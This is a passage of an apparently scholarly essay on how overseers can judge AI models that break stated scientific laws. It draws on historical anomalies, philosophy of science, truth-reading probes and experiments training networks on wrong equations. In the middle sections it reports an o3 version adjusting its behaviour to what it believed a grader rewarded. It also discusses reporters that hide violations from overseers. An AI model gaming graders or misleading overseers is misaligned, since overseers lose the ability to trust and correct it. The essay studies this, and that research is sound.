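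Replication guards against faulty measurements and lucky results, but only if it uses new data. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) gave two AI agents the same American health survey and told both to use defensible methods. They instructed one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no connection. The first reported a small association with a p-value of 0.0006, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one so strong. The second reported an effect close to zero, with a p-value of 0.855. More analyses of the same survey would not have settled the matter. Fa and Culjak conclude that overseers should treat such outputs as hypotheses until experiments confirm them, and should use agents to look for ways a claim could fail.

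A systematic pattern among violations can show that they are not random slips. Suppose half of a model's questions concern fast objects, and all 20 of its violations fall in that half. Unrelated mistakes would do this about once in a million times. *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* (Mayo, online 2022) recommends distinguishing patterns of error to test assumptions separately from the main theory. But a pattern shows only that the violations have a common cause, which may be a fault such as the missing ½, since that would also produce regular errors.

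An overseer can also require the new answer to agree with the old law wherever experiments have confirmed it. In Newton's mechanics, an object of mass m and speed v has momentum mv. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (Schapiro, Black and Varshney, 2025) uses the relativistic formula, mv/√(1 − v²/c²), where c is the speed of light, as an example of a changed rule that keeps the old one as a special case. At 30 kilometres per second, roughly the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the relativistic momentum is about 5 parts in a billion larger than Newton's. At 60% of the speed of light, it is 25% larger.

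This requirement rules out many errors, because a wrong answer often contradicts existing measurements. But it can't identify the right replacement, because a wrong formula such as mv(1 + v²/c²) can also agree with Newton's at everyday speeds. The requirement is less useful for an unproved mathematical assumption, where checking many cases may reveal nothing about the one where the assumption fails. It can also mislead if the old measurements share a fault, since a correct answer would then disagree with them.

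These signs may not be independent. If the test of a new prediction and its replication both use the same miscalibrated instrument, the overseer has only one piece of evidence but may count it as two.

### Whether the marks can decide in advance

The philosopher Imre Lakatos built two of these signs into a general rule. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, he treats a theory as refuted only when a better one exists. The better theory must explain the old one's successes and predict facts that the old one made improbable or forbade, and some of these predictions must succeed. An overseer could write this rule down today as a standard for accepting violations. The overseer could check by logic alone whether an answer makes new predictions, but confirming them, Lakatos adds, "may take an indefinite time".

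On this view, a conflict with observation is not enough to show that a violation is a discovery, because such conflicts are so common. In the talk introduced by LSE's *Science and Pseudoscience Overview and Transcript*, Lakatos says all scientific theories face "an ocean of counterexamples". A capable model could probably find an unexplained observation to support almost any violation.

Thomas Kuhn (1977), in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, listed five standards that scientists share: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness in producing new findings. He denied that they form a rule that dictates a choice, because they are imprecise and can conflict. An answer that breaks a law may fit new measurements better but contradict neighbouring theories that work well, and two competent scientists can then disagree without either making a mistake. Duhem had earlier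 left such decisions to scientists' "good sense", and admitted that each side in a dispute usually claims to have it.

In *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, John Norton objects to calling such standards values, because that suggests people are free to choose them. He argues that whether a standard leads to true theories is a fact about the world that people have to discover. If he is right, overseers could record how often violations with a given sign turned out to be correct, and replace the assumed 90% and 5% with measured rates. But for most laws, they would have few confirmed exceptions to count.

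The rates could also change once a model learns what its overseers look for. The late version of o3 in Højmark and colleagues' experiment adjusted its behaviour to what it believed the grader rewarded. If training rewards answers for looking like discoveries, more of the remaining errors will look like discoveries too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend both suggested that a theory's success depends largely on the talent and resources of its defenders. A superhuman model could defend a false answer more skilfully than any person, so the overseer should give little weight to how well it argues and much more to results it cannot influence.

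Kuhn and Lakatos thus disagree less than it may seem on the points that matter for oversight. An overseer can decide beforehand which experiment would count for or against a violation. But neither Kuhn nor Lakatos offers a procedure that is guaranteed to settle a fundamental change in theory by a given date. Rejecting the model's answer outright in the meantime would treat missing evidence as evidence against it.

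### When the model's concepts do not match the law's

A model can also break a law because it uses different concepts from the person who wrote it. Suppose a lump moving at 60% of the speed of light hits an equal lump at rest, and the two stick together. If momentum is mass times velocity and the masses add up, the merged lump must move at 30% of the speed of light. Under relativity, it moves at one third of the speed of light. In units where each lump has mass 1 and light has speed 1, the momentum as defined in the overseer's constraint is 0.6 before the collision and 0.67 after it, which registers as a violation.

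The relativistic answer conserves momentum, which is 0.75 both before and after the collision. It uses a different formula for momentum and a different rule for mass, since the merged lump has about 6% more mass than the two original lumps combined. An overseer who knew only the older concepts would conclude that the model had rejected conservation of momentum, when it had kept the principle and changed the quantities it applies to. A physicist can explain the difference here because both theories describe the same measurable speeds.

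*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a harder case, in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people watch through cameras that a thief might fool. The AI may represent the theft internally in terms that nobody recognises, so its overseers train a "reporter", a component that turns the AI's internal state into answers to questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. A reporter that translates what the AI represents would do well on those cases, but so would one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage. The paper examines a series of training methods meant to favour the translator and describes a way each could fail.

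A reporter that predicts human conclusions would report that a stated law holds even where it fails, because a person relying on the law would conclude that it holds. The overseer would then see no violation to investigate.

Later researchers tried to read truth directly from a model's internal activity. One method looks for a signal that gives opposite values to a statement and its negation, but Gorbett and colleagues note in their survey that it can find a prominent feature unrelated to truth instead. They also trained a detector to find false claims that two models both accept. Given a false claim and a true one that both models accept, the detector ranked the false one as more suspicious 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but only 64% to 66% of the time on unfamiliar data. Guessing would give 50%. A true exception to an accepted law is likely to be unfamiliar, so the lower figures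 are more relevant.

In *The Legibility Problem*, Carter (2026) expects AI systems to produce findings in concepts that do not map onto human ones, and connects this with Kuhn's view that scientific revolutions replace concepts. Carter proposes software that translates between human and AI science. People could check its translations only where they already understood the answer, which is the same difficulty they would have with the reporter.

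An overseer can avoid part of the problem by asking the model for predictions in terms they both share, such as an instrument reading or the number of patients who recover. Carter points out that people have taken the diabetes drug metformin for over 70 years, although nobody fully understands how it works. Human experiments and clinical trials led to its use, and similar tests could support a model's answer without anyone translating the model's theory. The tests could justify relying on the answer in the conditions tested, but would leave open whether the law is false or the model means something else by its terms.

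## Scientific laws that fell and laws that held

Nineteenth-century astronomers found that Uranus and Mercury strayed from the paths predicted by Newton's law of gravity. The French mathematician Urbain Le Verrier proposed in both cases that an unseen planet was pulling on the visible one. He was right about Uranus, but Mercury strayed because Newton's law was inaccurate.

### Uranus and Mercury

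Alexis Bouvard published tables of Uranus's future positions in 1821, but the planet soon departed from them. By the mid-1840s the gap was about two minutes of arc, a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity followed a slightly different rule so far from the Sun, while Bouvard suspected an eighth planet. Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was exact and calculated where an unseen body would have to be to explain the gap. He sent the position to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. Galle found Neptune within one degree of it on 23 September 1846, the night he received the letter. A random guess along the zodiac would be that close about once in 180 tries.

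Mercury's orbit is an ellipse whose nearest point to the Sun slowly moves round. This point moves about 575 seconds of arc per century by modern figures, and the pull of the other planets explains all but 43 of them. In 1859 Le Verrier put the unexplained part at 38 seconds and proposed a planet, or a group of asteroids, inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer reported seeing a small object cross the Sun that year, and in January 1860 Le Verrier announced the discovery of the planet Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it for decades but never confirmed that it existed.

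In November 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity, his new theory of gravity, moves the nearest point forward on every orbit by an extra angle of

6πGM / (ac²(1 − e²)) radians,

where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the orbit's longest diameter and e a measure of how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this is 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians. Over the 415 orbits in a century it adds up to 43 seconds of arc, and Einstein had no adjustable number with which to force the match.

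In 1894 Asaph Hall proposed another formula. Newton's force falls with the square of distance, and Hall changed the exponent from 2 to 2.00000016, a value he chose to fit Mercury's orbit. The same change would shift the Moon's orbit by about 140 seconds of arc per century, and by 1903 Ernest Brown's work on the Moon had ruled out a shift that large.

Suppose an overseer in 1845 had required a model's predictions for Uranus to match the path computed from Newton's law and the known planets. This constraint would have rejected the planet's true future positions because the list of planets was incomplete, even though the law was accurate. If the overseer had let the model add unseen planets, the constraint would have accepted Neptune. But in 1859 the same freedom would also have allowed Vulcan, a planet that does not exist, and the constraint would still have rejected Einstein's formula for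 Mercury's orbit.

Mercury's orbital anomaly lacked the signs of a discovery in 1859 because nobody had a rival theory to test. A model that produced Einstein's formula then would have seemed slightly wrong, since its figure of 43 arcseconds per century disagreed with the accepted 38 until Simon Newcomb corrected the latter in 1882. But the model would also have supplied other predictions, such as the bending of starlight near the Sun, which astronomers confirmed during the eclipse of 1919. Historically, anomalies often came decades before the theories that explained them. A capable model might produce both on the same day, which would let its overseers start testing much sooner.

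### Beta decay and parity

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron and turns into a different nucleus. If these were the only products, conservation of energy and momentum would allow the electron only one energy. But James Chadwick found in 1914 that the electrons had a continuous range of energies. The Berlin physicist Lise Meitner trusted the law. According to *James Chadwick* (2020), she insisted that all the electrons must start with the same energy and blamed the experiments for the spread.

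Charles Ellis and William Wooster tested this in 1927 by measuring the heat from decaying bismuth. *Construction and Analysis of a Many-Body Neutrino model* (2009) explains that if every electron started with the same energy and lost some on the way out, the heat per decay would equal the highest energy in the range, 1.16 million electronvolts. If the electrons started with different energies, the heat would equal the average. Ellis and Wooster found the average, roughly a third of the maximum, so about two-thirds of the expected energy was missing.

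The experiment had little immediate effect. *Wolfgang Pauli 1900 to 1930* (2010) quotes the impression of Abraham Pais, a physicist and historian, that physicists did not at first appreciate how serious the situation was, and suggests that Pauli had still not seen the paper in February 1929. By then Niels Bohr, a founder of quantum theory, was ready to suppose that energy was conserved only on average. *Neutrino, parity violaton, V-A* (2018) notes that Werner Heisenberg entertained the idea as late as 1932.

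Wolfgang Pauli kept the law of conservation of energy by proposing, in a letter of December 1930, that an unseen neutral particle, later named the neutrino, carried off the missing energy. *Neutrino Physics* records that he called this a "desperate remedy". Enrico Fermi built the particle into a theory of beta decay in 1934, and *Symmetries and their breaking in the fundamental laws of physics* (2020) reports that the theory correctly predicted the shapes of the energy curves. Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls estimated the same year that neutrinos interact so rarely that one could typically cross light years of lead. Physicists detected them beside a nuclear reactor in 1956.

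The upper limit on electron energies had favoured Pauli's answer from the start. It matched the value that the law predicted for the whole decay, as *Supernova Model Discrimination with Hyper-Kamiokande* (2020) points out. If single decays could create energy as well as lose it, some electrons should have exceeded that limit.

An automatic constraint would have done badly here even though its law was true. A program that added up the energies of the electron and the nucleus would have marked every correct measurement as a violation, and a network trained on that sum alone would have learned to predict the single electron energy that Meitner expected. Allowing for an invisible particle would have removed the false alarms, but the constraint could then have ruled out much less, because such a particle can account for any missing energy. The constraint would have become a strong test again only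 when Fermi's theory predicted how often the electron gets each share of the energy.

Twenty years later a similar defence of a conservation law failed. The law of conservation of parity implies that the mirror image of any physical process can also happen. By the mid-1950s physicists knew of two particles, then called theta and tau, with the same mass and lifetime. One decayed into two lighter particles and the other into three, and the two sets of products had opposite parity, meaning they behaved differently under reflection. If parity was conserved, theta and tau had to be different particles that happened to match in every other way.

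In 1956 Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang reviewed the existing experiments and found good evidence for parity conservation in electromagnetism and in the strong force that binds nuclei. They also found that nobody had tested it for the weak force, which causes beta decay and the decays of theta and tau. They suggested several experiments, and Chien-Shiung Wu carried one out with colleagues at the US National Bureau of Standards.

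Wu's team cooled radioactive cobalt to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei. A mirror can reverse a nucleus's spin without reversing the direction in which its electrons leave. So if the mirror image is equally possible, equal numbers of electrons must leave along the spin and against it. In the experiment, more left against it, by a margin of tens of per cent. The team had its result in January 1957, and within days a second group found the same kind of asymmetry in the decay of other particles. Pauli, who had been right to defend energy conservation, had written that he would bet a large sum on the experiment finding no asymmetry.

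A constraint based on parity would have required a model to describe two particles where only one existed and to predict equal counts in Wu's experiment. Before that experiment, and without relying on any new theory, Lee and Yang found the strongest sign that the constraint might be wrong by checking which processes the evidence for the law covered. An overseer could do the same.

In 1928 Richard Cox and two colleagues had already scattered electrons from beta decay and seen an asymmetry that physicists now generally interpret as an effect of broken parity. The result attracted little interest at the time.

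### Quasicrystals and faster-than-light neutrinos

On 8 April 1982 the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman wrote "10fold???" in a laboratory notebook, as Physics Today's *Nobel Prize in Chemistry honors the discovery of quasicrystals* (2011) recounts. He had sent a beam of electrons through a rapidly cooled alloy of aluminium and manganese, which produced a pattern of sharp spots that looked the same after a tenth of a turn. Crystallographers took sharp spots as proof of a periodic crystal, one that repeats the same block of atoms at regular intervals, and no periodic crystal can have that symmetry.

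The second half of this reasoning is a theorem. If a rotation by an angle θ carries a repeating pattern in a plane onto itself, the rotation can be described with whole numbers in terms of the pattern's own steps, so 2cos θ must be a whole number. This holds for a half, a third, a quarter and a sixth of a turn. For a fifth of a turn 2cos θ is about 0.62, and for a tenth it is about 1.62, so neither rotation is possible. Shechtman's alloy refuted the belief, based on experience, that only periodic structures give sharp spots, but it did not contradict the theorem.

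John Cahn, who co-wrote the 1984 paper announcing the discovery, recalls in *Quasicrystals* (Cahn, 2001) that he first suspected a twin, in which five ordinary crystals meet like slices of a cake. Each slice has an angle of 70.5°, so five of them nearly fill a circle. But twins produce rows of evenly spaced spots, and the alloy's diffraction pattern had none. The team also tried to explain the pattern with a periodic crystal whose repeating blocks were up to 2.5 nanometres across, but found none that fit.

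Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, proposed a twinned crystal built from larger blocks, each 2.67 nanometres across and containing 1,168 atoms. He put the chance that this structure was wrong at 1 in 10,000. According to Cahn, it fitted the data from powdered samples but not the published pattern from a single crystal, and Pauling later replaced it with a block of 820 atoms. As of 2001, Cahn knew of no report of either structure being found. In 1992, a commission of the International Union of Crystallography redefined a crystal as any solid with "an essentially discrete diffraction pattern", whether or not it is periodic. *Quasiperiodic materials crystal redefined* dates the end of the last objections to about 1994.

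A structure-finding program limited to periodic crystals would have searched for the best answer the rule allowed, and might well have returned something like Pauling's. An overseer would have seen a detailed structure that obeyed the law and fitted part of the data. Yet the first paper already contained the evidence against that answer, because it reported looking for features that the twin and the ordinary crystal would show, and not finding them.

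OPERA, an experiment under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy, led to the opposite outcome. It detected neutrinos sent 730 kilometres through rock from CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. In September 2011 the team reported that the neutrinos arrived about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. Over a 2.4-millisecond journey, that implied they were about 25 parts in a million faster than light. The effect was six times its estimated uncertainty, so random noise would produce one that large less than once in 100 million attempts.

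OPERA's result seemed to have some of the signs of a discovery. In CERN's *OPERA experiment reports anomaly in flight time of neutrinos*, the team's spokesperson says that "many months of studies and cross checks" had found no fault. Earlier direct measurements at comparable energies did not exclude the result. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector*, cite one that allowed neutrinos to exceed the speed of light by up to 40 parts in a million, and another, from the American experiment MINOS, that found an excess of 51 parts in a million, with an uncertainty of 29. In November 2011 OPERA repeated its measurement with much shorter pulses of neutrinos, and they still arrived early.

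Other evidence counted against the anomaly. In 1987, neutrinos from a star that exploded about 168,000 light years away reached Earth within hours of its light. Had they exceeded the speed of light by 25 parts in a million, they would have arrived about four years before the light. Defenders of the anomaly could answer that those neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of CERN's, so a new effect that grew with energy might not have noticeably sped them up.

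In December 2011 the team measured the delay in the 8.3-kilometre optical fibre that carried the time signal underground and found that the delay was 73 nanoseconds longer than in 2006 and 2007. A badly connected cable was letting through too little light, which made the receiving circuit respond late. A second fault, a clock that ran slightly fast, had partly hidden the first. The repeat in November had used the same timing system, so it could not have exposed either fault.

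Older data could have revealed the timing fault. Adam and colleagues describe cosmic-ray particles that crossed both OPERA and LVD, a detector 160 metres away with its own clock. The difference between the two clocks jumped by about 73 nanoseconds in August 2008 and jumped back when technicians reconnected the cable. In March 2012 ICARUS, another experiment under the mountain, reported seven neutrinos that had travelled at the speed of light. OPERA's new measurement in May, described in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2012), found that neutrinos arrived only 0.6 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, well within the uncertainty of about 3 nanoseconds.

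A model forbidden to accept anything faster than light would have correctly rejected the OPERA result on the first day, nine months before the physicists finished investigating. A model held to the constraint on crystals would have rejected Shechtman's correct result just as confidently. The two cases differed in how thoroughly the investigators had ruled out particular errors. Shechtman's colleagues had identified the likely errors and shown that the traces they would leave were missing. The OPERA team had checked everything it could think of, but its whole result depended on one chain of clocks and cables.

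### A rule of thumb that became a law

In 1924, Julius Bredt published a rule about molecules in which two rings of carbon atoms share a bridge. Under the rule, a double bond cannot start at a bridgehead, one of the atoms where the rings meet. A double bond normally keeps the atoms around it in one plane, but at a bridgehead the rings twist those atoms out of the plane.

Bredt's rule always had exceptions. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry's definition exempts rings large enough to bear the strain, and Cosmos' *Chemists break 100-year-old rule with fresh class of molecule* notes that chemists had already made some short-lived molecules that broke the rule. But UCLA's *Organic chemists take on “Bredt’s Rule” 100 years later* says many textbooks simply called such molecules "forbidden".

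In 2024 Neil Garg's group at UCLA published a practical way to make several of the molecules that Bredt's rule forbids. The chemists start with a stable molecule that carries a silicon group beside the future double bond. Fluoride strips the silicon away, another group leaves, and the double bond forms at the bridgehead. The product is too unstable to keep, so a second chemical in the flask reacts with it at once to form a stable compound. The chemists infer from these compounds that the forbidden molecules existed.

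UCLA's announcement calls Bredt's rule "just not true". A chemist commenting in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reacción a "Organic chemists break century-old Bredt's rule"* was more careful, saying that the rule is not generally applicable and that nobody can isolate the new molecules. The chemist's description fits the evidence better. The rule is still a good guide to which small-ring molecules a chemist can keep in a bottle, but it is wrong about which ones can exist long enough to be useful.

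In the other cases an observation clashed with a law, but Bredt's rule mostly kept chemists from looking for one. "People aren't exploring anti-Bredt olefins because they think they can't," Garg said of the molecules the rule forbids. Zhou and Li measured a similar effect in a language model, which had almost stopped attempting solutions that it could finish. A molecule generator with Bredt's rule as a hard constraint would never have proposed Garg's targets, so its overseer would have had no violation to review.

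| Case | Anomaly | What settled it | Time taken | Automatic constraint at the time | Signs of a discovery at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uranus (Newton's law held) | 2 minutes of arc | Sighting of Neptune | 25 years | Rejects true positions unless it allows unseen planets | None against the law; the predicted planet appeared in one night |
| Mercury (Newton's law failed) | 43 seconds of arc per century | General relativity | 56 years | Accepts Vulcan, rejects relativity | None before 1915 |
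| Beta decay (energy conservation held) | Two-thirds of the energy missing on average | Fermi's theory, then detection of the neutrino | 20 years, then 22 more | Rejects true energies unless it allows unseen particles | None against the law; the upper limit on energy supported it |
| Parity (failed for the weak force) | One particle that seemed to have two parities | Wu's experiment | About 4 years | Rejects the right answer | Nobody had tested the law for this force |
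| Quasicrystals (periodicity failed) | Tenfold symmetry | Exclusion of twins, many more examples, a new definition | 10 years | Rejects the right answer | Strong, in the first paper |
| OPERA (the speed limit held) | 60 nanoseconds | A repaired cable and independent clocks | 9 months | Rejects the error | Misleading: a large effect, repeated with the same clock |
| Bredt's rule (failed as a ban) | Molecules that textbooks ruled out | A practical synthesis | 100 years | Stops the model proposing them | Known exceptions |

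### Laws that proved false and laws that kept a narrower range

All four of the laws that failed are still accurate enough to use under some conditions. Einstein's formula adds 43 seconds of arc per century to the motion Newton's law predicts for Mercury, and only about 0.002 for Uranus. Newton's law is inaccurate for both planets, but nineteenth-century astronomers could detect only the error for Mercury. An overseer could keep Newton's law as a constraint and allow a larger margin of error where gravity is stronger.

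Parity conservation has a sharper boundary. It holds, as far as anyone has measured, for electromagnetism and the strong force, and fails badly for the weak force. The overseer therefore needs to exempt weak processes from the constraint. Widening the margin of error instead would weaken the constraint where it is reliable and still reject Wu's result. For crystals, the theorem needs no change, but the overseer has to stop applying it to every solid that gives sharp diffraction spots.

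Other accepted views had to be abandoned almost entirely. Until the 1960s, most geologists held that land masses could move up and down but not sideways. Alfred Wegener argued in 1912 that the continents had drifted apart, citing their matching coastlines, rocks and fossils. *When Do Anomalies Begin?* (Lightman and Gingerich, 1992) recounts that the idea stayed controversial until patterns of magnetism on the ocean floor supported it and the theory of plate tectonics supplied a mechanism. Adding a condition or a margin of error would not have saved the old view as an account of the Earth's history, so an overseer would have had to delete it from the stated laws.

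An equation can also remain useful after scientists reject the theory it came from. Eighteenth-century chemists thought heat was a substance, caloric, that could not be created or destroyed. Caloric does not exist, but treating heat as conserved still gives the right temperature for a mixture of hot and cold water. A constraint based on that equation would be reliable for such mixtures but would fail for a steam engine, which turns heat into work.

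When an anomaly first appears, nobody knows which of these repairs the law will need, if any. Lee and Yang's review showed that it helps to record where people have tested each law, but an anomaly at the edge of the tested range can still be a false alarm. Mercury was the planet in the strongest gravity and Uranus was the most distant one known, so both tested Newton's law at an extreme. OPERA's claim also went beyond the precision of earlier measurements at similar energies, but a cable problem had caused the result.

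### Why remembered cases give no base rate

Four of the seven laws in the table failed, but that fraction doesn't measure how often laws fail, because the laws were chosen to compare failures with successes. Any list drawn from famous episodes has a similar problem. Suppose scientists report 1,000 anomalies and 10 of them are real discoveries. If historians write about nine of the discoveries and 1% of the errors, their readers will see nine discoveries and about ten errors. Those readers would conclude that nearly half of all anomalies are real discoveries, when the true figure is 1%.

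People remember the OPERA false alarm because it made headlines. Far fewer remember the 17-keV neutrino. Several laboratories thought they saw this heavy neutrino in beta decay from 1985 onwards, but better experiments in the early 1990s found no trace of it. Researchers who find an error such as a loose cable before publishing usually leave no record of it. *When Should Science Act on an Interstellar Anomaly?* (2026), which concerns possible signs of alien technology, accordingly concludes from history only that serious anomalies need protection from both dismissal and overinterpretation.

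Some true anomalies are also forgotten. Lightman and Gingerich collected five facts that most scientists recognised as problems for the old theory only after a new theory had explained them. One is that objects of different mass fall at the same rate. By the late nineteenth century Loránd Eötvös had confirmed this to a few parts in a billion, and physicists took it as given. Newton's theory offered no reason for it, but this seemed strange only after Einstein made it the foundation of general relativity. Lightman and Gingerich add that such facts are hard to document because nobody at the time wrote them down as problems. A constraint could not have flagged this one, since it agreed perfectly with Newton's law, so an overseer who reviews only violations will miss discoveries of this kind.

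Philosophers who expect today's theories to fail often cite 12 abandoned ones that Larry Laudan listed in 1981. In *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Moti Mizrahi objects that Laudan chose those examples to support a conclusion. Mizrahi instead searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", and drew 40 of the 1,046 resulting entries at random. Scientists still accept 32 of the things these 40 entries describe, such as electrons and enzymes. They have abandoned three, including the ether that was supposed to carry light, and still debate five.

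Three out of 40 is 7.5%, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%. The 7.5% figure is probably too low, because dictionaries of current science mostly cover ideas that survived, even when they include some discarded ones. Mizrahi also quotes an estimate that half of all scientific work dates from the last 15 to 20 years, which means many accepted ideas have had little time to fail.

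An overseer needs to know how often reported violations of laws are correct, and even a perfect version of this count would not measure that. Mizrahi counted things that theories say exist, whereas an overseer writes down laws, and the case of caloric shows that one can survive when the other is abandoned. An earlier sample by Mizrahi did include 40 laws and also found that more had survived than had been abandoned, but the philosopher K. Brad Wray called that work preliminary. More importantly, the share of laws that eventually fail is not the share of reported violations that are correct. A law might survive 500 false reports and be overturned by the next, in which case the failure rate would be one in one counted by laws but one in 501 counted by reported violations.

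Many anomalies are still unresolved, so they have no outcome to count. *Cosmology and Convention* (2017) lists several that have lasted long enough to acquire names, such as the "lithium problem", a mismatch between how much lithium the standard theory of the early universe predicts and how much astronomers observe. Most cosmologists treat these as puzzles to solve within the theory, but they treated the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is speeding up as a reason to change it. To learn how often changing the theory is the right response, someone would have to list anomalies when researchers first report them and follow every one, including those that researchers later quietly drop.

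## Experiments with networks trained on a wrong equation

Researchers can train a neural network on an equation they have deliberately made wrong. They then know the size of the error, whereas nobody in 1859 could say how wrong Newton's law was for Mercury. This lets them measure the error's effect on the network's answers and find out whether the usual checks would have revealed it.

Most of these experiments use physics-informed neural networks, which take a place and a time and return a quantity such as the temperature there. Software calculates exactly how fast this output changes over time and across space. It inserts these rates into the equation at thousands of scattered points and records the residual, the difference between the equation's two sides. Training reduces the training loss, which is the average squared residual plus any errors at the edges of the region and at the starting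 time, where the researcher supplies the correct values. Researchers who also have measurements add another term to the loss, as the survey *Adaptive Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2025) describes. Without measurements, the network learns almost everything from the equation, much as Stewart and Ermon's network learned heights from the law of gravity.

### Wrong coefficients in fluid equations

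McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks*, changed one number in an equation and trained networks on the altered equation without measurements. The change imitates the mistake of an engineer who copies an outdated value or mixes up units. They used three standard problems. Burgers' equation is a one-dimensional model of a fluid in which steep fronts form and viscosity smooths them. The lid-driven cavity is a square box of fluid whose lid slides sideways and makes the fluid circulate. The coefficient in its equation is the Reynolds number, which is higher when viscosity matters less. In convection-diffusion, a current carries a pulse of a substance along while the pulse spreads out.

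The experiments raised each coefficient by 5% to 200% and compared the resulting networks with others trained on the correct equation. The table gives the change in the solution as a share of the solution's overall size.

| Problem | Error in the coefficient | Change in the solution | Loss with the correct equation | Loss with the wrong equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation | 5–200% | 0.6–8% | 0.011 | 0.0001–0.006 |
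| Cavity, Reynolds number 100 | 5–100% | 13–42% | 0.0033 | 0.0051–0.0127 |
| Cavity, Reynolds number 400 | 5–100% | 26–71% | 0.0088 | 0.0071–0.0089 |
| Convection-diffusion | 5–200% | 2–40% | 0.000006 | 0.000008–0.000025 |

At Reynolds number 400, the loss with a wrong equation stayed within the variation between runs, even when the solution changed by 71%. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Cavity networks trained on the same correct equation from different random starts differed from one another by 18% on average and by up to 28%, and a 5% error in the coefficient changed the solution more than a 10% error did. The changes of 56% and 71%, from coefficient errors of 50% and 100%, are too large to be due to chance.

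The networks had learned roughly the right solution to the wrong equation, rather than simply training badly. Mathematicians know the exact solution of Burgers' equation, and tripling the equation's coefficient changes that solution by about 7%. Tripling the coefficient changed the networks' solutions by 8%.

The loss cannot reveal the mistake because the program calculates the residual with the same false coefficient. A network that perfectly solved the equation it was trained on would have a loss of zero, whether that equation was true or false.

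A wrong equation can produce a lower loss than the right one. Using a Reynolds number of 600 instead of the correct 400 shrinks the viscous term by a third, which also shrinks part of the residual. After 25,000 training steps, the average loss was 0.0063 for the wrong value and 0.0075 for the right one. Longer training with a more precise method reversed the order, which McShannon and Dietrich attribute to the flow at 600 being harder to learn. At Reynolds number 100, the wrong equations raised the loss by up to about four times. But when McShannon and Dietrich tried a loss of 0.01 as an alarm threshold there, 38% of the networks trained on the right equation exceeded it.

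Published reference values for the cavity were not much more help. Networks trained at 600 had errors 1.0 to 1.8 times as large as those of networks trained at the correct value of 400, but even the networks trained at 400 were 10% to 63% off. An overseer who had some of the right answers could easily have attributed the extra error to imperfect training.

### Recovering the coefficient from the network

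McShannon and Dietrich propose an audit that works out which coefficient a finished network obeys. It applies when the coefficient multiplies a separate part of the equation. Burgers' equation, for example, is

uₜ + u·uₓ = ν·uₓₓ,

where u is the fluid's speed, uₜ its rate of change in time, uₓ its slope in space, uₓₓ its curvature and ν the viscosity. Let A be the list of values of the left side at many points, and B the list of values of uₓₓ at the same points. The residuals are then A − νB, and the sum of their squares is

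AᵀA − 2νAᵀB + ν²BᵀB,

where AᵀB means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. This sum is smallest where its slope with respect to ν, −2AᵀB + 2νBᵀB, is zero. The value of ν that fits the network best is therefore

ν̂ = AᵀB / BᵀB.

Suppose a network's documentation lists the coefficient as 0.10, and at three points A is (0.16, 0.29, 0.46) and B is (1, 2, 3). Then AᵀB = 0.16 + 0.58 + 1.38 = 2.12 and BᵀB = 1 + 4 + 9 = 14, so the estimate ν̂ = AᵀB / BᵀB is about 0.151. Someone probably trained this network with 0.15. The average squared residual is 0.0124 with the documented value but 0.0001 with 0.15, so training with 0.15 would have looked successful.

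A real network never satisfies its equation exactly, so ν̂ will differ slightly from the coefficient used in training. To estimate this uncertainty, the audit divides the points into 64 tiles, draws tiles at random 400 times and recalculates ν̂ each time. It flags the network if ν̂ lies more than 2.576 standard errors from the documented value.

For Burgers' equation, the audit flagged 3 of 300 correctly trained networks, a false-alarm rate of 1%. It flagged every network with a coefficient error of 2% or more, and 9 of 12 with a 1% error. After longer training, it flagged none of 30 correct networks and 8 of 12 with a 1% error. If 1 in 100 networks were wrong by at least 2%, a false-alarm rate of 1% would make about half of all flags false.

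These rates apply only to Burgers' equation. The audit works well only if the network fits its own equation closely. In the standard cavity problem, the lid's speed jumps at the corners, which no smooth network can reproduce. The recovered coefficient was off by 11.9%. Making the speed fall smoothly to zero at the corners reduced the error to 0.085%.

### A wrong value in both the equation and the architecture

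McShannon and Dietrich also studied the Córdoba–Córdoba–Fontelos equation, a simplified model for studying how a smooth flow can break down in finite time. Near the breakdown the solution keeps its shape while shrinking at a particular rate, and smooth solutions exist only at isolated rates, one of which is about 1.1808. Here the network's architecture also uses the rate to set the coordinates and how quickly the output fades with distance.

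When the researchers falsified the rate in the equation but not in the architecture, the network learned a compromise between the two rates, and the audit recovered only about 45% of the error. A more sensitive measure was ρ = |A − ν̂B|²/|A|², the share of A that even the best coefficient leaves unexplained. In the three-point example, ρ is about 0.0008. An error of 0.2% in the rate raised ρ to about eight times its usual value.

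When they used the same wrong rate in both places, the conflict disappeared. For errors of up to 2%, ρ stayed within the range of correctly trained networks, and the audit returned the false rate to within 0.11%. If the documentation gives that rate too, nothing looks wrong. Yet the network closely approximates a smooth solution that probably does not exist at that rate. To find the mistake, a researcher would have to retrain at many rates, with much greater precision, and see which rate allows the smallest residual.

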